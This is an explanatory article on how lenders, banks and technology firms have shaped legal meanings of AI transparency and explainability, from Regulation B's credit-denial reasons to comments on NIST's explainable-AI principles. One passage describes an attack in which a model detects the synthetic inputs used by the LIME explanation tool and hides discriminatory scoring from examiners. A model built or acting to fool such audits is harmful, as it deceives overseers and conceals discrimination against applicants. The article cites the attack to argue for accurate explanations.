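# How regulated firms shape the legal definition of AI transparency

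## What transparency duties are and how firms influence their wording

A transparency duty for artificial intelligence (AI) is a legal requirement to tell someone outside a firm that the firm uses an AI system, how the developer built it, how well it performs, or why it produced a particular result. Lenders, insurers, employers, hospitals and the companies that train the largest models all face such duties in at least one jurisdiction. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before anyone called their scoring software AI. Other duties are more recent, such as those in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, adopted in 2024.

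Many of these laws use a word like "transparent", "explainable" or "meaningful" without specifying what would satisfy it. Officials, standards committees, courts and the firms that must comply then have to work out, for example, whether a two-line notice is enough. Firms ask for particular wording while a text is still in draft, and afterwards they give the word a working meaning through their everyday practice.

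### One loan refusal

Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a post by a law firm that advises companies on AI, describes a bank that turns down a mortgage application. The bank's letter tells the applicant that her credit score is low, she has too much debt for her income, and her collateral is worth too little. It adds that two delinquent accounts and heavy use of existing credit lowered her credit score. A model probably produced a score and a recommendation, and a human underwriter then agreed or disagreed.

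**Transparency** is the broadest of the terms that apply to this refusal. The bank is transparent to the extent that it tells the applicant, or any other outsider, that a model scored the file, what data it used, how often it errs and why it scored her as it did. **Explainability** is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for the model's output in terms a given person understands, which the letter attempts to do. **Interpretability** is the degree to which a person can follow how the model itself works, without a separate explaining tool. If the bank uses a scorecard that adds points for income and deducts them for late payments, a clerk can redo the sum by hand. If it uses a large neural network, nobody can, and the bank needs a second method to produce reasons.

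That second method produces an after-the-fact explanation. Two common tools, Shapley values and LIME, estimate how much each input moved the output, but the estimate may not match what the model computed. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, lists inaccuracy, instability and misleading results among the weaknesses of such techniques. A letter can therefore give a plausible reason, such as the applicant's debt ratio, and be wrong about what tipped the score. If she pays down her debt and applies again, she may be rejected again.

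Sources define transparency and related terms differently. *AI RMF 1.0*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, ties transparency to "what happened", explainability to "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability to "why" it did so and what that means to the user. Under these definitions, the reasons in the mortgage letter belong under interpretability. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) notes that much of the technical literature instead uses explainability for the reasons behind outputs and interpretability for a system's inner workings. Debevoise limits transparency to disclosing that a person is dealing with AI or with AI-made content.

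How explainability is defined affects who gets an explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found no commonly agreed definition among financial authorities. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, says the affected person should get easy-to-understand information about how the system arrived at the outcome. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, asked in 2021 how far bank personnel reasonably understand the system's processes and outcomes. A bank could fully meet the Comptroller's test without telling the applicant anything.

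### Who needs to know what

Debevoise argues that a loan applicant needs only the main reasons for a decision, since a human loan officer could not list every factor and its weight either. This is a fair point about applicants, but it is weaker for an official looking for discrimination, because a model applies the same unstated weights to every file it scores and the official wants to see them.

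*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) treats transparency as a relation, in which a system is transparent to someone to the degree that it can answer the questions that person legitimately has. Its test case is a recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before using it. A rejected candidate asks why they were rejected, a recruiter asks how the scores were produced, and an auditor asks whether all candidates were treated equally, and no single document answers all three questions. Four kinds of recipient matter for AI law generally.

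- The affected person (borrower, patient, job applicant) needs to know that a system played a part, which facts about her counted, and how to object. What she needs depends on her rights. Brännström and colleagues cite the legal scholar Margot Kaminski on this: someone with a right to correct errors has to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination has to see the factors.
- The professional user (underwriter, doctor, recruiter) needs to know when to overrule the system. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* adds a more mundane need, an explanation good enough for a file note or a reply to a regulator. An explanation that helps a user defend a decision will not always help the same user doubt it.
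- The regulator needs technical documents, test results and sometimes the model itself, and has to be able to compare many decisions at once. The international association of insurance supervisors accepts this difference: in guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, it expects firms to give supervisors and auditors fuller technical information than policyholders.
- The public, which includes researchers, journalists and possible customers, needs information it can compare across firms. The usual vehicle is the model card, a short document on a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. An audit of more than 32,000 of them found the information often missing or uneven, according to Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway*.

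Smith and colleagues also surveyed 400 people about generative AI. Among the people who build the systems, the group closest to writing the disclosures, 53% thought current transparency practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of policymakers and 28% of ordinary users. The policymaker figure is rough because it comes from only 56 people, recruited mostly through personal contacts. The survey measured how well people felt served, not whether they could act on what they learned.

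### From statute to office routine

A vague word in a law gets its meaning in stages, and firms can take part in each one. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a study of the EU's AI Act, treats some of the vagueness as unavoidable and even useful, because it lets the affected groups negotiate what an abstract requirement means in practice. In the United States, the stages are roughly as follows.

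1. **Statute.** The legislature sets a broad duty and commonly leaves the detail to an agency. Firms lobby over definitions, exemptions and thresholds. A vague word may suit them well enough, since it moves the argument to a place with fewer spectators.
2. **Draft rule.** The agency proposes specific requirements. Beforehand it may publish questions or meet interested parties, and a firm that frames the problem at this point influences everything after it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy*, interviewed AI policy experts in 2024, and those experts named agenda-setting more often than any other channel of industry influence.
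3. **Comments.** The Administrative Procedure Act generally obliges the agency to invite comments and consider them, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, explain. Anyone may send a comment letter, meaning a written submission on the draft. Large firms and trade associations, the bodies that lobby and comment on behalf of an industry, have staff whose job it is.
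4. **Final rule.** The agency issues the binding text, usually with a preamble that responds to the comments. Firms can challenge the rule in court, and the agency writes with that in mind.
5. **Guidance.** The agency sets out how it reads the law or what it expects, without the binding force of a rule. Firms press for clarifications, examples and safe ways to comply.
6. **Standard or code.** A standards body writes a technical specification, and its committees include experts from the firms that will use it. In the EU, a firm that follows a harmonised standard (one that the European Commission has cited officially) enjoys a presumption that it complies with the law. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can also rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties.
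7. **Everyday compliance.** Lawyers, compliance officers and software vendors choose a template and decide what goes into it. Regulators may then accept what has become normal.

Few duties pass through all seven. The AI Act relies heavily on standards and codes, and some American states go from statute to compliance with little in between. Non-binding documents can also go through a comment process. NIST, for example, published draft principles for explainable AI, held a workshop in response to the comments, and issued a final version in September 2021.

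### How to read a case

Tracing what happened to a word during this process requires comparing the early text, the requests from firms and others, the final text, and what recipients can do with the information they receive. Other groups' requests matter as much as the firms', because a request that consumer groups also made is poor evidence of industry influence.

A draft rule might require lenders to disclose every factor that lowered an applicant's score, along with its weight. If a bankers' association asks for "the main reasons" instead and the final rule adopts that wording, a mortgage applicant whose lender lists delinquent accounts as a main reason can dispute one that isn't hers, but she cannot find out whether her postcode, which the lender didn't list, also counted against her.

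Two criteria, neither of them a legal term, help in judging that result. A disclosure has *oversight value* if the recipient can use it to find an error, contest a decision or enforce the law. It has *compliance convenience* if the firm can satisfy the duty with information it already holds, without examining, changing or revealing its model. A definition can have both. The lender's software may well produce the main reasons automatically, and they still let the applicant catch a mistake. A notice that "we may use automated tools" is just as convenient but gives her almost nothing she can use. The model's source code would be inconvenient for the lender to disclose and useless to her, although a regulator's examiners could make good use of it. Firms' approval of a definition is therefore, on its own, little evidence of whether it has oversight value.

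### What a match between request and text proves

The bankers got what they asked for, but that alone does not show that they captured the agency. Regulatory capture means that regulation serves the industry's interest over the public's, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has long argued that people diagnose it too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) require that regulation move consistently or repeatedly from the public interest towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An analyst therefore has to give an account of the public interest that others can dispute, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that the industry deliberately pushed hard enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

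An industry's gain from a rule doesn't prove that the industry captured the agency. The agency may have drifted or made a mistake, or it may have served the public in a way that also suited business. Carpenter makes the same point about correlations in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), arguing that agency decisions can match industry's wishes because the interests of industry and the public coincide on that question. In 1927, for example, the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers attributed this to established stations keeping out competitors. Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found essentially no evidence for that explanation. Listeners and equipment manufacturers had also supported the decision.

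The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the standard for regulatory capture "exceptionally demanding" and points out that, by Carpenter and Moss's own admission, perhaps no case meets it without controversy. In an essay on ProMarket, Carpenter proposes the intent of the statute as a more workable benchmark for the public interest. This benchmark is of limited help with transparency duties, because if the legislature wrote "meaningful" without defining it, the dispute is about what the legislature intended.

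A claim of influence is more modest than a claim of capture, and documents can support it. The evidence is stronger if the agency credits a particular comment in its preamble and changes the text accordingly. Credit without a change is much weaker evidence because agencies often cite comments they go on to reject, partly to build a record that will stand up in court, according to work by Love that Tran and colleagues describe. Copied wording is good evidence if the phrase was absent from the draft and from earlier official texts, since otherwise the firm may have been quoting the agency. Meeting records show who had access and when, but seldom who persuaded whom. They are much stronger evidence when the text changes soon afterwards in the direction the visitors wanted.

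### Meaning that comes from compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how firms can also shape the law without asking for changes to it. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it closely. Employers responded with written policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices, which their lawyers and personnel managers promoted as what the law required. Judges then began to treat the presence of such structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without checking whether they worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of the law comes from the organisations it governs.

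Edelman and colleagues tested the theory in *When organizations rule* (2011) on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999, and found that judges increasingly deferred in this way. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiffs lacked clout and when the case depended on features of the organisation that a court cannot observe. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015) attributes part of employers' advantage in these cases to the same inference.

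This might carry over to AI, because a model's reasoning is very hard to observe, while an inspector can easily check for a model card, an ethics committee or a standard notice. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) extends the theory to AI policy, drawing on Ari Waldman's work on privacy law, where vague, process-based rules let corporate lawyers and compliance staff be the first to decide what the law means. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) warns of "symbolic compliance", in which firms adopt the documents and review procedures that regulators expect but otherwise change little. The extension is plausible, but the court data concern job discrimination, and nobody has a comparable set of decisions on AI transparency.

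*Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a response to Edelman's book, argues that managers' reworking of the law is not always harmful. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) examines the conditions under which symbolic structures might be effective. For example, a bank may adopt a loan-refusal template only to show compliance, but the template can become useful once it includes a field for the disputed account and someone at the bank reads the replies.

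Edelman's account also fits poorly with Carpenter's test for capture, which requires intent. A definition of transparency could shift towards what firms find convenient without any lobbying or plan, and the applicant would be no better off for the lack of intent.

### What firms know and regulators do not

There is a strong case for letting firms help shape transparency rules, because they have information that officials may lack. An official drafting a rule on loan refusals may not know, as the lender does, that the lender's model uses several hundred inputs, or that the top reason it reports can change when the applicant's income changes slightly. A rule written without this knowledge might demand reasons that lenders can't honestly give, and lead them to invent some. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable" for this reason, and use the word "capture"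 only for influence that leads to an outcome against the public interest.

In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter report the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that regulators in complex fields need specialised information from business, so their decisions may favour industry even when they pursue the public interest. He argues that the result can still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Moss and Carpenter add that complexity does not always have this effect. In American drug regulation, they say, the information that regulation itself produces has overcome the problem.

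The lender that knows how unstable the reasons are also knows which disclosures it would rather not make, and officials often have no independent way to tell a technical limit from a preference. Officials can also adopt an industry's view without being bought, which James Kwak calls cultural capture. Firms' expertise does not necessarily reach officials through formal comments. In Tran and colleagues' sample of comments on AI, businesses cited less evidence relative to the length of their comments than other commenters did.

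## Reasons for credit denials, 1974 to 2011

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from turning people down because of their sex or marital status, but it did not require them to explain a refusal. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules under the Act. Its Regulation B, in force from October 1975, went further than the Act by including a printed statement of reasons for lenders to use when they denied or terminated credit. In 1976 Congress added a duty to give reasons to the Act itself.

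The White House's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976) is the file that President Gerald Ford's staff assembled before he signed the amendments, which extended the ban on credit discrimination to race, religion, age and several other grounds. The Senate bill required lenders to give reasons for denying credit, but the House bill did not. The negotiators who merged the two bills kept the requirement, but they specified that the reasons had to be "specific" and let lenders that acted on 150 or fewer applications a year give them orally.

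Under the final text, a lender that refuses credit, withdraws it or worsens its terms must either send its reasons or tell the applicant that she has sixty days to ask for them. Lenders call this letter an adverse action notice. A statement of reasons is valid only if it contains "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Congress did not define "specific" or set the number of reasons a lender must give.

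The consumer affairs office of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare argued that lenders who had to explain credit denials would have an incentive to judge people only on relevant criteria. It also expected applicants who knew the reason to check it against their credit reports and correct any mistakes. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, an earlier law on credit bureaus, already gave them the right to do so.

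The office noted that much of the criticism in Congress concerned the cost of written notices. It thought the extra cost would be negligible, since the earlier law already required lenders to notify anyone they refused because of a credit report. The exemption for small lenders partly addressed the criticism. Lenders may well have prompted that criticism, but the file lists it as coming from members of Congress.

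### The checklist

The Board published draft rules for the amended Act in July 1976, which banks received in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B Implementing the 1976 Amendments* (1976). For the requirement that lenders give "specific" reasons, the Board reused its existing form. The form's list of reasons was identical to the 1975 list apart from a new title, and a lender that completed the form properly would comply. A lender could instead write its own statement, at its own risk.

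When Congress introduced the word "specific," the Board responded with a checklist it had already drawn up. Lenders may have influenced that 1975 checklist, but the record does not show that they negotiated the meaning of "specific" after the statute passed.

Creditors' influence on the application forms is easier to document. The Board wrote that many creditors had struggled to design lawful forms and had spent substantial sums on them. It responded by adding model forms to its text, and a lender that used one could be sure of complying. This is strong evidence of influence because the Board described the problem that its change was meant to solve.

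The range of sample forms for refusals then grew. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (1985) circulated a proposal for a broader selection, and by 2008 the Federal Reserve Board's *Appendix C to Part 202* contained ten sample notices of various kinds. The Federal Reserve Board (2003) completed a revision after receiving about 750 comments, in which industry opposed most of the major changes but asked for additional or clearer reasons on the model forms. A longer checklist saves a lender's staff from writing their own explanations and gives applicants a better chance of receiving a reason that fits their case.

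Under the Board's notes to the forms, a lender whose real reason is missing from the list does not comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". A lender that counts only bank references, for example, must write "insufficient bank references" rather than tick "insufficient credit references", because an applicant with a good record at a finance company would otherwise draw the wrong conclusion. These notes became important much later, when the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied them to AI models.

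By 1979 courts had decided only a handful of reported cases under the Act, so for most lenders the Board's text was in effect the law.

### Whether a score is a reason

Credit scoring made it harder to say what counted as a reason for denial, because a scoring system compares the applicant's total points with a cutoff. The 1976 amendments allowed such systems to consider age if they were statistically sound. To meet that standard under the Board's draft, a lender had to build the system from its own experience with past borrowers (or a similar lender's), test it on applicants it had not used to build it, and retest it from time to time. The lender could set the cutoff according to its own business judgment.

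Fair Isaac, the company that developed the best-known scoring systems, sold them partly as a way to comply with the new law. Fortney (2010), in *Keeping Score on Credit Scores*, told a House subcommittee that during the dispute, Fair Isaac and other developers argued that the score was the only accurate reason for a refusal, because the decision depended only on whether the applicant's total was below the cutoff. Fortney was a lawyer for the retailer JC Penney when the amendments took effect in 1977, and she later ran the Federal Trade Commission's credit division.

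The argument has some merit, because in a system that only adds points, no single factor causes a denial, and many different improvements could have prevented it. But accepting the argument would have made the duty to give reasons meaningless for every lender that bought a scoring system, since an applicant told only "your score was too low" has nothing she can check.

On the most important question in the history of the duty to give reasons, the leading scoring firm asked for a definition that would have suited it very well. According to Fortney, neither Congress nor the Board's staff was persuaded. Regulation B requires a lender to give the "principal reason(s)" for a refusal, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. Fortney was speaking more than thirty years later, but there is little reason to doubt her, since her career was largely on the industry's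 side and she was describing a defeat for it.

### Four reasons, without how or why

In 1985 the Board proposed gathering its scattered answers to questions from lenders and enforcement agencies into an official staff commentary. It left the main provisions of Regulation B almost unchanged, explaining that creditors, enforcement agencies, and consumer and civil rights representatives generally wanted them kept. Lenders consult the commentary, now called the official interpretation, to find out how specific their reasons for denying credit must be. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over the regulation in 2011, maintains the current text.

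- A lender must disclose the principal reasons. The regulation sets no number, but disclosing more than four is "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".
- The reasons must relate to, and accurately describe, the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If a system scored the age of the applicant's car and this was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant cannot see the connection.
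- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".
- A lender that uses a scoring system may choose its own method for picking the reasons. One acceptable method is to take the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the cutoff. Another is to measure the same shortfall against the average for all applicants. Any method with substantially similar results to either is also acceptable.

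The second rule is strict, and the other three are lenient toward lenders. None of the four allows a lender to invent a reason, but the last gives lenders considerable freedom to choose which true reasons to report.

It is unclear who chose the number four. The Board's 1976 discussion of the statement of reasons set no limit. By 1999 a trade association was quoting the sentence about four reasons to the Board as settled text, so its letter cannot be the source of that sentence. Fair Isaac had the expertise to suggest the two averaging methods, but the record does not show that it did.

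Fortney told the subcommittee that the rules "required creditors to select the four principal factors", but the number four was only advice. If an experienced compliance lawyer and former enforcement official remembered it as a fixed quota, many lenders probably applied it as one. Edelman described this kind of change, in which a rule gets its working meaning from the people who comply with it.

### A scorecard with five factors

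The two averaging methods can produce different denial letters for the same person. Suppose a lender scores five factors and approves anyone with 200 points or more, and an applicant scores 135. The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the cutoff | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 44 | 4 | 72 | 32 |
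| Use of existing credit limits | 35 | 47 | 12 | 55 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 18 | 40 | 22 | 42 | 24 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 30 | 18 | 28 | 16 |
| Recent applications for credit | 30 | 41 | 11 | 38 | 8 |
| Total | 135 | 202 | 67 | 235 | 100 |

If the lender compares the applicant with people who only just passed, its four reasons for denying her are length of credit history, time in current job, use of existing credit limits, and recent applications for credit. Payment history ranks last, so the lender leaves it out. If the lender compares her with all applicants, payment history ranks first and the lender leaves out recent applications.

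The difference arises because people who barely pass the cutoff are not typical applicants. In this example they also have poor payment records, but steady jobs and few recent applications made up for it. The applicant's late payments therefore stand out among all applicants but not among those who barely passed.

Both letters would be lawful. The official interpretation forbids a lender to omit a factor that was a principal reason, but the lender's choice of comparison group determines which factors are principal. If the lender raised the cutoff to 235, the people just above it would probably have better payment records, and late payments might then appear in her letter under the first method as well, even though her own record was the same.

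The choice could harm her. If some of the points she lost for payment history come from someone else's account, a letter that lists payment history first shows her where to look for the error. After reading a letter that omits it, she would think she needed to wait for a longer credit history and stay in her job. She could still find the mistake by requesting her credit report and reading all of it, but she would have no particular reason to do so from the letter.

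She would not learn from either letter that she missed by 65 points. If the scorecard gave at most 100 points for payment history, a perfect record would raise her score only to 195, and she would be denied again after years of paying on time. An applicant who treats the listed reasons as instructions could follow one completely and still be denied.

Fair Isaac's old objection partly holds, because choosing reasons from a total score requires a comparison that the scoring itself never makes. The Board accepted more than one reasonable comparison and let lenders choose, which was convenient for them. Lenders could calculate the averages while developing or using the system. The denial letters were still useful for oversight, because every reason on either list is a factor on which the applicant lost points.

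### The argument over combined systems

Many lenders approved applicants with high scores, refused those with low scores and sent those in between to a loan officer. In *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1999), its proposed revision of Regulation B, the Federal Reserve Board said that if the officer turned down one of these applicants, the lender would have to draw its reasons from both the score and the officer's review.

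The American Financial Services Association's *Comment Letter to Federal Reserve Regarding Changes to Regulation B* (1999) objected to requiring lenders to draw reasons for denial from two stages. The association represented 367 companies that extended about a fifth of US consumer credit. It called the requirement an unreasonable burden that would force lenders to disclose "more information than is likely to be understandable to denied applicants". It also cited the Board's own advice that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The association argued that drawing reasons from two stages was unworkable if lenders could not say that the score was too low and should not give more than four reasons.

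The association used advice about how many reasons to list to resist a rule about which part of the decision those reasons had to cover. This argument is weak, because a lender could take two reasons from the score and two from the officer and stay within four. Under the association's preferred outcome, an applicant might learn why the officer had doubts but never learn which factors had led to the officer's review.

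The Board did not accept the association's argument about which reasons the list had to include. The official interpretation now requires reasons from both stages when an application falls into the middle band and the lender refuses it after review. It adds that giving more than four reasons in total is unlikely to help the applicant. This addresses the association's concern about the number of reasons and may have been influenced by the letter, but it only repeats the Board's existing advice.

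### "Key factors" and the credit score

A lender that bought a credit score from a credit bureau did not calculate the score itself and might not know how the bureau's model worked. In the 1990s, consumers generally could not see their scores. California's legislature passed a bill in 2000 to make the scores available to them. While the bill awaited the governor's signature, members of the U.S. House of Representatives held a hearing on whether federal law should follow. One member complained that most of the industry seemed to assume that scores were flawless.

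Fair Isaac took part in these debates. American Banker's *Full text of letter from Fair, Isaac & Co* (2000) reproduces the company's letter about the bill to Adam Schiff, then a California state senator. *Consumer Understanding and Awareness of the Credit Granting Process* (St. John, 2003) presented Fair Isaac to the US Senate's banking committee as a leader in improving Americans' financial literacy. At the end of that year, Congress amended the Fair Credit Reporting Act to give consumers access to their scores and the "key factors" that had lowered them.

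The statute defines key factors as all the relevant elements or reasons that adversely affected a person's score, in order of their effect on it, but generally limits the total to four. The list may include five if the number of recent inquiries into the person's credit file is a key factor. Fair Isaac's letter and testimony show that the company had access to legislators, but not that it wrote the limit. Congress could have taken the number from the Board's official interpretation, which already used four by 2003.

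An amendment in the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform law required refusal letters to include the credit score and its key factors. The requirement covers anyone who takes adverse action based on a score from a credit report, which can include landlords and insurers as well as lenders. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011) added the new disclosures to the model notices.

The key factors behind a credit bureau's score can look like a lender's specific reasons for denying credit, but they explain only the score. Suppose a lender refuses a man because his income is too low for the loan. His letter might give insufficient income as the reason and also report that high card balances lowered his score. Paying off the cards would probably raise his score, but his income would still be too low. The official interpretation therefore does not allow a lender to give the key factors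 in place of its own reasons.

The key-factor rule is stricter than Regulation B in one respect, because it requires the factors to be listed in order of importance. Under Regulation B alone, an applicant given four reasons cannot tell whether the first lowered her score by thirty points or three.

In December 2011 the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) reissued the regulation with no new substantive duties. It kept the advice that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help applicants, the averaging methods for choosing those reasons, and the permission to leave out how or why a factor counted against an applicant. Lenders still used these provisions when models with far more inputs than a scorecard became common.

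### What a short list leaves out

The argument for a short list of reasons is that people will read and use it. A woman who has just been denied a mortgage does not want forty factors with decimal weights, and a lender could bury an embarrassing reason by disclosing everything. Requiring lenders to give the principal reasons forces them to choose. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare also hoped that applicants would check the reasons against their credit files, which is practical only if there are few reasons to check.

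The Board's advice about four reasons is a judgment about helpfulness, and the official interpretation gives no evidence for the number. Congress did not treat four as a limit on what a reader can take in. Since 2011, a single letter may contain four reasons for the decision and another four or five key factors for the score.

The share of an applicant's shortfall that four reasons explain depends on how many inputs the model uses. On the five-factor scorecard, they account for 63 of the 67 points by which the applicant trailed people just above the cutoff, or 92 of the 100 points by which she trailed all applicants. If a model spread a 100-point shortfall evenly over 200 inputs, four reasons would account for two points. The letter would look the same and could still comply with the advice. The advice suited scorecards that a clerk could add up, but it becomes less useful as the number of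 inputs grows.

A lender can keep a denial letter short without keeping the rest secret. It could put the main reasons in the letter and give the full comparison, including the cutoff and the reference group, to any applicant who asked. Regulation B allows this but does not require it. The argument that letters should be easy to understand supports keeping them short, but it is a much weaker argument for withholding the details from applicants who ask. Lenders have an obvious interest in treating a case for short letters as a case for withholding details.

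Someone looking for discrimination needs the second page most. Congress anticipated part of this problem in 1976, when it wrote that nothing in the Act stops a court or agency from obtaining a lender's credit standards through legal discovery. Fortney's experience at the Federal Trade Commission suggests that this access works. She testified that scoring made enforcement easier because officials could examine the criteria lenders applied instead of guessing at a loan officer's thinking. A private applicant can obtain the same material only after suing, and the four reasons in her letter may not suggest that she should.

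## Explainability for bank models and the NIST principles, 2011 to 2021

Regulation B requires lenders to give loan applicants reasons for adverse decisions, but bank supervisors want to understand lending models because a bad model can lose a bank a great deal of money. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which set out how banks should keep their models under control. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, and the Federal Reserve replaced it in 2026.

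The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates. It does not mention AI, but this definition covers both a credit scorecard and a neural network. Model risk is the harm that follows when people act on a faulty model, or use a sound one for a purpose it was not designed for.

Before a bank relies on a model, someone has to assess its *conceptual soundness*, the quality of its design and construction. The developers need evidence for the method and variables they chose, and they should have compared their approach with alternatives. If a scorecard gives points for time in the current job, for example, a reviewer would ask why job tenure should predict repayment and whether the data came from people like the bank's customers. She would also change the tenure slightly to see how far the score moves, because a large jump can mean the model is unstable.

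A model's reviewer should generally not be its developer. Supervisors expect *effective challenge*, which is criticism from objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The two agencies warned that a model's users are less likely to question results that favour them. For example, a lending manager with a target for loan volume has little reason to object to a model that approves too many people.

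The documentation standard comes closest to a definition of explainability. Records of a model must be detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and key assumptions. This requires far more than a denial letter does, because the reader has to be able to follow the model itself. But the agencies listed developers, users, control and compliance staff, and supervisors as the people good documentation serves, and refused applicants never see it.

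Much of this came from the banks. The agencies drew on industry experience as well as their own, and they wrote that many of the activities they described were already common practice. But they also told banks to reject models whose flaws were too severe to fix and to review every model at least once a year, so they did not defer to industry practice the way the judges in Edelman's study deferred to employers.

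The standard is looser for models that a bank buys. If a vendor does not give full access to its code, the bank can rely more on varying the inputs and on comparing the results with another model's. In a white paper on the guidance, Google argues that code need not be disclosed to judge whether documentation is good enough. That is a fair reading of the guidance, but Google also argues on commercial grounds that disclosure would deter developers from sharing their best technology with banks. Google also wants regulators to accept global standards as presumptive evidence of compliance, much as the EU does with harmonised standards.

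Machine learning makes conceptual soundness harder to show. A developer who picked twelve variables can defend each one, but nobody can do that for a model that found its own combinations among several hundred. Banks therefore turned to after-the-fact explanations such as partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes as one input changes. Burt and Hall, a lawyer and a data scientist who advised companies on AI, reported in *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper* (2020) that such techniques were quickly becoming a mainstay of model risk documents. They also reported that lenders worried about spending years and millions of dollars on an explanation method that turned out to be inaccurate or that regulators would not accept.

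### NIST's draft of August 2020

NIST cannot settle that worry by issuing rules, because it is a measurement institute and not a regulator. It presented its four draft principles of explainable AI to stimulate a conversation about what people should expect of machines that make decisions.

- *Explanation*: the system gives evidence or reasons for all its outputs.
- *Meaningful*: individual users can understand the explanations.
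- *Explanation accuracy*: an explanation correctly reflects the process that produced the output.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions its designers planned for, and with sufficient confidence in its output.

If a bank refuses a mortgage applicant and writes to her that she has too much debt, the letter meets NIST's explanation principle whatever reason it gives, and the meaningful principle if she understands it. It meets the accuracy principle only if debt did lower her score. This is separate from whether the bank was right to refuse her, because a model can correctly predict that someone will default while the letter gives the wrong reason. Under the knowledge limits principle, a model built on data from people with credit histories should not score her if she has none.

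The final version of *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that shows why accuracy needs its own principle. The explanation tool LIME generates slightly altered versions of an applicant and records how the model scores them. A dishonest developer can build a model that detects these artificial applicants and scores them by a harmless rule, while scoring real people by a discriminatory one. LIME then reports the harmless rule, and an examiner who relied on the tool would miss the discrimination.

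NIST lists 54 submissions on the draft. The submitters include Bank of America, the credit bureau TransUnion, the AI lending company Upstart, Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce, several academics, and a few advocacy groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. No group on the list specialises in borrowers' rights.

### Whether every system needs an explanation

The Bank Policy Institute, an association of leading US banks, argued in its *Comments on the Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft NISTIR 8312)* (2020) that the amount of explanation should be proportional to a system's risk, and that NIST should not require explanations for every system. Banks might hold consumer lending to a higher standard than fraud detection or customer authentication. The institute quoted Lael Brainard, then a Federal Reserve governor, who had said in 2018 that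 an unexplainable tool might still be worth using under appropriate controls.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2020), which represents large technology companies, objected to the same premise. It wrote that a medical diagnosis or a mortgage decision needs an explanation, but an app that turns a profile picture into a Renaissance portrait probably does not. ITI was more worried that policymakers would turn the principles into a requirement for all AI. It asked NIST to avoid the word "obligates", to call the principles "attributes", and to state that nobody should yet use them to test or certify products.

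The portrait app example is hard to dispute. Fraud detection is a more difficult case because a bank has good reason not to show fraudsters what its model looks for, but a customer whose payment the model blocks may need an explanation as much as a refused borrower does. The institute would leave such choices to each bank's risk management. SR 11-7 focuses that process on the bank, and the harms it names are financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. The institute said banks also weigh the impact on customers, but customers cannot check this.

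The institute also changed the meaning of proportionality. Under SR 11-7, a bank with few, simple models can do less validation than one with many complex models, but it still has to understand the models it uses. The institute wanted some systems to be exempt from providing explanations at all.

### Who has to understand

The institute thought tailoring explanations to individuals would be difficult, if not impossible, for many systems, and wanted NIST to judge meaningfulness across groups of users. It also asked who would decide whether an explanation was understandable, and what would happen if a developer understood it but a customer did not.

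The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a think tank that promotes policies favourable to data-driven innovation, found a contradiction in NIST's draft, which defined "meaningful" by the individual user in one passage but allowed explanations tailored to groups in another. Read literally, the first passage would make the same system more meaningful to one doctor than to a less knowledgeable colleague. The centre asked NIST to choose between the two approaches and warned that explanations for individuals might reduce performance.

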